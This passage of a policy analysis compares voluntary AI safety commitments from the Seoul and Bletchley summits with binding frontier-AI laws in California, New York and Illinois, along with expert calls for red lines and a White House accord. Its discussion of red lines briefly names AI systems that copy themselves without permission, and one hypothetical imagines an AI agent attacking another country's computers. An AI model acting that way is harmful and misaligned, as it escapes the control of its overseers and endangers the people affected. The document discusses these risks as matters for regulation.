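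California legislators wrote into the law their findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough. Encode AI, a youth-led campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, said that it codified voluntary commitments by the largest developers. A press release from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, names Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had made such commitments. He could have meant the commitments made at Seoul, those made to the White House in 2023, or both.

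The law does not mention Seoul, and the committee's analysis lists three other inspirations: SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the expert report. SB 1047 is the strongest evidence that the summit was not decisive. Wiener introduced it in February 2024, three months before Seoul, so California was already considering compulsory safety protocols. Three of the four companies in his press release had also published frameworks before the summit.

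The Seoul summit probably made the law easier to pass. Most of the companies' frameworks came out after the summit, so by 2025 legislators could describe publishing one as normal practice. The companies would have found it hard to call the duty impossible, since they were already doing much of what it required. Anthropic supported the bill, though several industry associations opposed it or demanded changes. One would expect a voluntary text to have this kind of indirect influence, but this does not show that California would have acted differently without Seoul.

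The link to the summits' scientific work is clearer. The committee's analysis uses the three categories of risk in the International AI Safety Report, which governments had requested at Bletchley. It also quotes the report on the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt useless measures if they act early but may act too late if they wait for proof. Legislators therefore had material from the summits available when they considered the bill, though this doesn't show that it changed any votes.

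The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. The original bill came before California's SB 53, so New York did not get the whole idea from California, but the final wording is largely California's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as substantially modelled on the California and New York laws. Any influence from Seoul on these later laws probably came through California.

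### Enforcement in late 2026

Only the EU and California could enforce their rules by late 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists 1 January 2026 as SB 53's effective date, and the EU's AI Office has been able to impose fines since August 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official code (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026)). Illinois' law takes effect on the same day, but in the engrossed bill the framework and audit requirements begin only in 2028.

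Outsiders still have little official information for judging California's law. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are confidential, and the state's first anonymised report on incidents is not due until January 2027.

Stelling and colleagues note that it is also unclear what would count as a violation. For example, California's Attorney General could in principle ask whether OpenAI broke its own framework by continuing some of its work on GPT-6 Astra. He would first have to establish which document the law covers, since OpenAI has published a separate one for California and the EU. A court might then need a long time to decide whether the framework had required OpenAI to halt development. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be liable.

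A violation could still harm a company beyond the fine, because a court's finding that it had ignored its own safety rules might worry customers, insurers and investors. New York has stronger routine supervision. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and they pay for the office that supervises them. That office will have staff assigned to read the frameworks, which should make vague or missing provisions harder to overlook.

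The federal government might override all three laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome, Alston & Bird reported. The order does not itself repeal any state law, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, according to Reuters. A single national law would spare companies from following several sets of rules and could also cover developers that the states cannot reach. Its effect on safety would depend on whether Congress included audits and real penalties or copied California's weaker provisions.

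### Statements that asked for firmer limits

Some scientists and campaigners wanted governments to go well beyond publication. Their statements, like the summit declarations, are not binding, but they show which limits legislators could have chosen.

#### Ditchley Park, October 2023

Nineteen scientists and policy experts signed a joint statement after meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI released it on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the meeting. The other signatories included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI.

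They asked governments for:

- compulsory registration of models above a set level of capability, including open-source copies
- monitoring of large data centres and a record of AI incidents
- independent audits of frontier developers' security and models
- "red lines" that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, with all its copies

Before releasing their systems, and while training the most advanced models, developers would have to convince regulators that the systems would not cross the red lines. The signatories also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion.

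This would have reversed the usual burden of proof. Under the state laws, a developer may release a model without permission, and the Attorney General must show afterwards that the developer broke a rule. Under the Ditchley proposal, the developer would have to make its case to a regulator before release. Regulators already approve medicines and aircraft this way, but they have established tests for those products, and nobody yet has an equally reliable test for loss of control. A regulator might therefore block harmless models or approve dangerous ones. The proposal to shut down every copy is also impractical for open-weight models, because no government can find all the copies on private computers.

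At Bletchley, governments resolved to support safety research but adopted none of these compulsory measures. The three states have since adopted milder versions of some. All three now record serious incidents, New York and Illinois register large developers (but not individual models), and Illinois will require audits. None has adopted red lines, a spending requirement or approval before release.

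The statement also shows that Chinese and Western experts could agree on much stricter measures than their governments could. The experts were speaking for themselves, so they did not have to consider whether the measures would put their own country at a competitive disadvantage.

#### The call for red lines, September 2025

Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed it, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, several other Nobel laureates and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

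The signatories left governments to choose the lines, though the organisers suggested examples, such as bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without permission. Leaving the details open helped a varied group to sign, but it postponed the difficult task of agreeing on specific limits. Governments had already struggled with a similar task after Seoul, when ministers planned shared thresholds but never reported on them in a later declaration.

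Days after the call came out, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He was not replying directly to the signatories, but the kind of agreement they wanted would be much less effective without the United States, where most leading developers are based. Neither the New Delhi Declaration nor the Paris Call of November 2026 contains red lines.

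#### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

Outside critics had long asked for limits on frontier AI. In July 2026, employees of AI companies also asked governments for firmer limits by signing "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, though the limits would restrain them.

Their support makes it harder to dismiss the idea as ignorant of how the industry works. But a company risks little by endorsing a limit that does not yet exist, and a common limit might benefit those already in the lead. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission expressed this suspicion in September, when Dario Amodei proposed that companies coordinate to slow down. The best evidence of the two companies' sincerity would be their support for a specific law with penalties when legislators propose one.

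President Trump was unsympathetic to such requests. In September he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported.

### The White House accord and the dialogue with China

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. In October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

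The accord has some advantages over the state laws. Its signatories include Meta, which refused to sign either the EU code or the Paris Call, and they could appoint auditors well before Illinois requires them in 2028. But a company could also cite it to argue that legislation is unnecessary because the problem is already under control. The accord's value will depend on three points on which the Seoul commitments were weak: who chooses the auditors, whether they examine the models as well as the paperwork, and whether they publish what they find.

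Trump also reached an understanding with China's President Xi Jinping. After they met, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

A channel for incidents is modest, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, which is easy to imagine after the events of July 2026, officials could quickly explain that a test had gone wrong and nobody had ordered an attack. The two governments announced no limit on what either country may develop, and neither has to let the other inspect its models. They would need a way to verify compliance before they could rely on an agreement about red lines.

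### Voluntary promises or law?

Supporters of voluntary texts can point to their speed. Most of the existing frameworks came out within ten months of the Seoul summit. California took almost two years to get from the introduction of SB 1047 to SB 53 taking effect, which is long enough for a frontier model's capabilities to become common.

Voluntary texts are also easier to adapt. Legislators in all three states chose 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a frontier model, but developers are learning to train capable models with less computing power. California's Department of Technology will review the definition every year and can recommend changes, but the legislature would have to pass them. A company can revise its framework as soon as it discovers a new danger. It can also weaken the framework just as quickly, so this flexibility helps only if the company wants to be careful.

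A summit can also include countries and companies that no single legislature governs. Three Chinese developers accepted the Seoul commitments. California can require a framework from a foreign company that operates there, but it has no practical power over one that doesn't, and many smaller developers fall below its revenue threshold. Seoul's wider reach made less difference in practice, since none of the three Chinese developers published a framework.

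The case for law is strongest when a company has a reason to break its promise. A company can abandon a voluntary commitment when a rival catches up, but it would still have to obey SB 53. The duty to publish would also remain if the company changed its chief executive or a government lost interest in safety. California, New York and Illinois passed their laws while the federal government was moving away from binding rules.

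Laws can change too. New York reduced the RAISE Act's penalties before the act took effect, and Congress could override all three state laws. These laws also let companies rewrite their safety frameworks, so the requirement to publish a framework is more durable than the standards in it. To secure those standards, a legislature would have to set minimum thresholds or give a regulator the power to reject frameworks that are too weak.

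Governments can use summits and bilateral talks to agree on definitions, warn one another about incidents and bring in rivals, then use national law to require audits and punish false statements. Legislators in California found it easier to require frameworks once companies had shown that they could write them. If companies appoint the external auditors in the White House accord, legislators could then make that practice compulsory too.
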